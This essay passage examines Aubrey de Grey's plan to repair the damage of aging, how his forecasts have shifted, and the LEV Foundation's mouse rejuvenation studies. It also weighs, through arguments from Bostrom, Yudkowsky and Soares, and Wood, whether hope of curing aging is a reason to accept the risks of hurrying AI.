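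He left out that they did not find his own side's case compelling either. That half of their verdict matters more to a donor, because the value of a donation depends on the plan's chance of working, which can be small even if nobody can refute the plan.

His main reply is that repair requires much less knowledge than people suppose. A mechanic can replace a rusted part without knowing the chemistry of rust. He told 80,000 Hours that even the brain should be little or no harder to repair than the rest of the body, because researchers need only restore its cells and molecules to the state of a young adult's. This seems hasty, because people keep their memories in the connections between particular brain cells, and a new cell does not come with the connections of the one it replaces.

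The plan also needs several kinds of repair to work together. De Grey told Ascani that he would not expect any single therapy to lengthen life much, because the damage left unrepaired would still kill the animal at about the usual age. This answers the old complaint that no SENS therapy had ever extended a life, but it makes the plan riskier. If each of the seven kinds of repair had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all seven worked would be 21%. Donors may also have to wait until most of the work is finished to learn whether the plan was sound.

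In the talk, de Grey predicted that all or almost all of the key therapies would be in clinical trials by 2021. Ascani's *Why SENS makes sense*, a favourable review of the foundation's work written soon afterwards, reports that researchers had so far put working copies of only two of the thirteen mitochondrial genes into the nucleus, and only in laboratory cells.

### Who else would pay

His argument that aging research is neglected is more convincing. In 2012 he said that $50 million a year would be about right for the next several years, while most of the work was on mice. By 2019 he was asking for $250 million to $500 million over ten years. According to Ascani, the foundation spent about $3.6 million in 2018, and before 2016 it raised less than $2 million a year, excluding de Grey's inheritance.

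The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked why altruists should fund aging research at all, when selfish billionaires have every reason to want the cure for themselves. Billionaires had not filled the funding gap, and de Grey said their reasons were mostly irrational. Some praised the work but gave nothing, he said, because "their wives are against it".

Private investors had begun to put money in by 2019, but de Grey said they preferred the easiest projects, and his plan needs every kind of repair, including the hard ones. He complained that shares in Unity Biotechnology, which was developing drugs to kill worn-out cells, fell 20% after an early trial produced what he considered a really good result. The drug failed its next trial in 2020, so the investors may have been right to be doubtful.

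*How to evaluate neglectedness and tractability of aging research* (Ascani, 2019) turned this into a rule for donors, who should identify what longevity escape velocity (LEV) requires and then fund whatever others neglect most. The hardest problems are likely to be solved last, so solving them sooner does most to bring LEV forward. Ascani estimates that bringing it forward by one year would save 36.5 million people, each with about a thousand healthy years ahead. He nonetheless ranks aging second or third, after existential risk, if future people count. In a comment on Fight Aging!'s *Video and Transcript of Aubrey de Grey*, he warned against calling aging research by far the most effective form of philanthropy, since preventing extinction could "easily trump" it.

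Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to the movement, reviewed aging research in 2017. It identified four goals: restoring youthful patterns of gene control, clearing worn-out cells, replenishing stem cells, and growing replacement tissues. According to Ascani, the review covered the illness and disability that research might prevent in old age, but not the possibility of LEV. Anyone who takes LEV seriously would think this leaves out most of the benefit.

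Ascani also accuses the reviewers of dismissing SENS unfairly, but the footnote he quotes is milder than that. In it, the reviewers say that two of their goals resemble parts of SENS, that the lists otherwise differ, and that they do not claim progress on their own goals might make aging negligible. Ascani objects that SENS promises only to buy time for better therapies. He is right, but the plan's full name, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, makes it easy to think otherwise. Open Philanthropy did fund aging research, giving $7.6 million for the work of Irina Conboy and Steve Horvath, about twice what de Grey's foundation spent in a year.

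80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Aging was not on its main list in March 2026. Its archive has five items under "Ending Ageing", a topic filed under "Other pressing problems", and the oldest is the 2012 interview. The organisation stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI in April 2025, so the omission does not reflect a new assessment of aging. But it names factory farming and global health as the problems that would rank higher if AI and future generations mattered less.

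## Which comes first, and whether aging is a reason to hurry AI

Whether to prioritize aging or AI depends partly on timing. If machines smarter than people arrive long before a cure for aging, they might find the cure themselves, and donors to de Grey's mouse studies might wish they had spent the money elsewhere. If the cure comes first, people can be patient about AI. De Grey declined to judge other people's AI forecasts in 2006 and has said little about AI dates since, but he has said much more about what AI could do for biology.

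### AI as a biologist

In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked Aubrey de Grey whether a machine about as intelligent as a great scientist, with all the world's biological data in its memory, could bring about the Methuselarity in five or ten years. According to Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation with Aubrey de Grey on Aging and AI*, de Grey thought this highly unlikely if the machine only analysed existing knowledge. He said it would have to do experiments, and that better gene therapy would take "a lot of trial and error". He still fully supported building it, because even a small gain in time would save many lives.

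Fight Aging! added its own forecast that the next two decades would probably bring little more than incremental advances in expert systems. That proved wrong well before the two decades were up. De Grey's answer has held up better because it did not depend on AI progressing slowly. According to *The Best of the SENS AMA* (Hill, 2017), his foundation spent nothing on AI in 2017 because companies run by his friends were already using it well. He told the journalist Peter Ottsjö that AI won't solve aging without proper experimental data (*#18 Aubrey de Grey*, 2025), and repeated the point to McCormack in 2026. In Extrapolate's *How We End Aging in 15 Years*, he warned that simulations, even of single cells, can mislead without new physical measurements.

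In *Solving aging*, David Wood (2024), the part-time executive director of LEV Foundation, argues that AI would need a collection of results from treatments that repair aging, but nobody has one. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from a similar public collection of known structures that Helen Berman started in 1971 and scientists filled over five decades.

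He also quotes the best reply, from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei wants AI to work as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them through robots or human assistants, and he expects it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. This largely answers de Grey's objection, since he never said that AI could not run experiments. But AI cannot shorten the wait to find out how long mice live. LEV Foundation's first study took two years even though its mice were already middle-aged, and a similar study in people would take decades. AI might find a blood test that predicts lifespan early, but the test would still have to be checked against real lifespans.

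People who follow both fields disagree about how much AI matters to ending aging. In an online debate about AI risk, one aging researcher said that without artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can, the chance that anyone now alive will reach 200 is roughly zero. A critic in another debate doubted that even superintelligence would end aging quickly. A drug's side effects may take years to appear, whereas chatbot developers can see at once whether the chatbot's answers are any good. Both could be right, since AGI might be necessary but not enough. De Grey disagrees only with the researcher, because he thinks AI would help but people could defeat aging without it.

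### Twenty years of forecasts

De Grey told Future Timeline in 2015, "I think we'll reach the Methuselarity first, but I could be wrong." That same year he argued that recursive self-improvement was probably impossible, which would also suggest that the Methuselarity comes first.

For aging, he usually gives the date by which he thinks success is 50% likely, assuming researchers get enough money. His target has shifted slightly, from robust human rejuvenation in the 80,000 Hours interview to LEV in later ones. He also forecasts robust mouse rejuvenation (RMR), which means roughly doubling the remaining lifespan of ordinary middle-aged mice. The table includes his answers in *Interview with Aubrey de Grey*, which Ascani conducted around 2020.

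| Year of forecast | Source | Defeat of aging in people | RMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | De Grey's recollection in Hill | | 10 years (2014) |
| 2006 | De Grey's summit talk | 25–30 years (2031–2036) | |
| 2012 | 80,000 Hours | 25 years (2037) | |
| 2017 | Online question sessions, including Hill | 20 years (2037) | 5–7 years (2022–2024) |
| About 2020 | *Interview with Aubrey de Grey* | 17 years (2037) | 5 years (2025) |
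| 2025 | Ottsjö | 12–15 years (2037–2040) | Within 3 years (2028) |
| 2026 | McCormack | 12–15 years (2038–2041) | |

De Grey's predicted date for success in people has slipped by about six years in twenty. That is a respectable record, since the predicted cure has come closer rather than staying twenty years away. But his date for success in mice, which is supposed to come first, has slipped by fourteen years in twenty-one. In the mid-2000s his forecasts left at least 17 years between success in mice and success in people. By 2025 they left nine to twelve. He has therefore kept the human date fairly steady by allowing less time to turn a result in mice into treatments for people. He may have reasons for this. For instance, he told the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen that researchers now have several alternative ways to repair each of the seven kinds of damage. But he has not shown how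 many years that would save.

He blames the delays on money. In 2017 he said that the science had produced no nasty surprises and that he had been too optimistic only about funding. He told Ascani that with a really large budget from about 2005, researchers would have had at least an 80% chance of achieving RMR by the time of the interview. Nobody can check this claim, because researchers never got that budget.

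A forecast that assumes enough money is also the wrong one to compare with AI, since AI companies already have money. De Grey told Ascani that LEV would take about one and a half times as long without the extra funding. If that ratio still holds, his 2026 forecast becomes roughly 18 to 22 years, or the middle to late 2040s. He also told Jacobsen there is at least a 10% chance that LEV will take at least a hundred years, because researchers may hit unforeseen obstacles.

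### The first thousand mice

LEV Foundation's first RMR study began in early 2023. To succeed, treatments started at 18 months of age or later had to add at least 12 months to both the mean and maximum lifespan of mice that normally live about 30 months. No treatment had come close. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, de Grey credits rapamycin, a drug that mimics some effects of eating less, with adding perhaps three to four months.

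The study combined rapamycin with a senolytic (a drug meant to kill worn-out cells), a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes), and a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from young mice. LEV Foundation divided 500 male and 500 female mice into ten groups of 50 for each sex. One group received none of the active treatments, four received one each, four received all but one, and one received all four. This let the researchers see what each treatment did alone and what it added to the other three. Some mice had sham injections or other dummy treatments, in case the handling itself affected lifespan.

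The last mouse in the study died on 12 February 2025. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* calls the result a "qualified win", though the study missed the target the foundation had set. Mice given all the treatments lived longer on average than untreated ones, but the treatments did not radically extend the lives of the longest-lived mice.

The detailed results give mixed support to de Grey's theory. Males on all four treatments did better than males on rapamycin alone for most of the study. That is better than he had expected, because he had told Ascani that the benefits of repairs would not add up until researchers were fixing nearly everything. He has since changed his mind, telling Freethink in *Aubrey de Grey* that repairing one kind of damage seems to ease the pressure on the rest of the body.

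Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four treatments together. Females that received everything except rapamycin survived as well as the best groups for about a year, but their survival then fell to the level of the control group. The foundation infers that repair works but the damage returns, so mice need repeated doses. That may be right, but the result would look much the same if the other three treatments had done little lasting good in females. Rapamycin adjusts the body's chemistry, which is the approach de Grey has spent his career arguing against, and he admitted to Jacobsen that it "isn't even a damage repair intervention".

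The senolytic did not significantly lengthen life on its own, perhaps because the drug broke down in the gut, so the study is a poor test of removing worn-out cells. Fight Aging! takes a more favorable view than the foundation's own target would suggest, and says in *Treatment of Aging Will Require Combined Therapies* that the foundation seems to be proving its point about combining therapies.

For the second study, LEV Foundation plans to give 2,000 mice eight treatments in 20 combinations, with repeated doses of some. Every treated mouse will also receive rapamycin, so the other treatments will have to improve on it. One of them, a diet of modified fats that resist attack by free radicals, prevents damage rather than repairing it. Success would therefore be clearer evidence for combining treatments than for repairing damage.

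When it planned the first study, LEV Foundation expected to have mice for the second (RMR2) by the third quarter of 2023, if it could raise the money. It later hoped to start in the second half of 2025. *Progress at LEVF* (2025), a December newsletter, put the likely start of the main phase around the middle of 2026, with significant results in 2028. A pilot was under way in February 2026. The first study cost $3.5 million, and the second needs about $5 million. In 2025 the foundation also helped to release Aubrai, an AI agent trained on de Grey's research. Aubrai's first public post was titled "RMR2 should be funded", which gives some support to de Grey's view that biology is short of experiments.

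AI may be far more capable by 2028. If the task length that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours of November 2026, it would pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028. 80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that AI will transform the world by 2030. Neither is a forecast of a singularity, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, listed 14 ways people go wrong when thinking about AGI timelines. Still, de Grey's 2015 guess about which would come first now looks more likely wrong than right, because the date by which he gives LEV even odds is about a decade later than these dates for AI.

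### The case for hurrying

If AI comes first and can cure aging, people who want the cure seem to have a reason to hurry AI, even at some risk. Bostrom makes the most careful case for this in his 2026 paper on timing, where he counts only people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will die without it. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

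Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to one in three.

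The 97% figure is an average in which a small chance of a very long life makes up for a very high chance that everyone dies at once. Most people would not accept such a bet for their children. Bostrom then considers models in which each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

Bostrom's more useful question is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In a simple version of his model, everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Suppose, using numbers that are not Bostrom's, that launching today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by five percentage points. Deaths during that year offset only about 1.25 points of that gain, because one person in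 40 would lose a 50% chance of a long life. Waiting stays worthwhile for about nine years, by which time the risk is a little under 20%. If the risk started at 10%, a year's wait would gain one point and lose more than two, so launching immediately would be best.

Bostrom's own results show the same pattern, and the best delay is usually under ten years. Under many of his assumptions, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

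However, an annual death rate of one in 40 overstates the harm of a short delay. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, about 0.75% of people die each year, which is less than a third of that rate. The rate for people now alive would rise as they grew older, so the mistake matters less for long delays. The case for waiting is also stronger if we care less about the distant future, because most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life is a long way off.

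In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false choice. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but they expect a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone, including the sick people it was meant to save. For people who are dying now, they suggest other hopes, namely ordinary medical research, narrow AI that speeds it up, and preserving people's brains until doctors can revive them. De Grey evidently takes brain preservation seriously, since he told Future Timeline that he had signed up with Alcor, which offers it. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that nobody has asked the dying whether they want to risk their families' lives for a cure.

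Their phrase is a fair criticism of the 97% calculation, which compares launching now with never launching. It does not apply to the timing models, which already include delays. The main disagreement is over how large the risk is and how quickly research can reduce it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 has less time to wait than most people, calls speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

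Someone who believes de Grey's forecasts has much less reason to gamble on AI than someone who thinks ordinary medicine has no hope of defeating aging. Bostrom's simple calculation gives people 40 more years without superintelligence, but in 2015 de Grey gave a 40-year-old a 60% chance of escaping aging anyway. If that were everyone's chance, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 0.6 × 1,400 + 0.4 × 40, or 856 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 39%. Most people would still find that far too high.

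### Whether mice could make people more cautious

In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) uses this to argue for funding the second mouse study. He has often heard people say that superintelligence might kill them but aging certainly will. Because they see no progress against aging, they accept dangers from AI that they would otherwise reject. Wood argues that if researchers achieved RMR with existing tools, these people would see another way to escape death from aging and lose a strong reason to rush AI. He presents this as a hypothesis, grants that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive the race, and wants the mouse work to add to AI safety research, not replace it. He also has a conflict of interest, since he helps run the charity that would receive the money.

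De Grey also expects RMR to change opinion, but his aim is to win support for defeating aging. In his essay on the mouse, he predicts that the few aging researchers who often speak in public would at last dare to give dates. Famous podcasters would then take up the cause, voters would demand action, and governments would start a war on aging on the scale of the response to COVID. He does not mention AI risk in the essay. Wood is the one who claims that success in mice would make people more careful about AI.

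Bostrom's arithmetic supports the direction of Wood's argument, since better prospects without superintelligence should lower the risk that a rational person will accept. But actual people may not reason this way. De Grey has long complained that most people are in a "pro-aging trance" and tell themselves that aging is natural or even a blessing. If he is right, most people cannot be tolerating AI risk out of despair about aging, because they are not hoping for a cure. Wood's argument then applies mainly to the minority who already want one. And if RMR broke the trance, many more people could become impatient for treatment and willing to let a powerful AI speed it up.

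Wood's view of data makes this worse. He says AI cannot solve aging yet because the experimental results are missing, and that the mouse studies would supply them. With those results, AI would be more useful against aging, and gambling on it would be more tempting.

Wood offers only conversations as evidence, but researchers could test his claim fairly cheaply. They could give a random half of a group a credible report of rejuvenated mice and the other half unrelated medical news, then ask everyone what risk of catastrophe they would accept to get superintelligence ten years sooner. The subjects should include AI developers and investors, since changing the minds of people with no influence on the race would not slow it. If those who read about the mice accepted less risk, that would support Wood. He would also need evidence that the effect lasts, and that it changes what people build as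 well as what they tell a survey. Researchers could question the same developers before and after the second study reports its findings, which would at least show whether results from real mice have the effect he expects.
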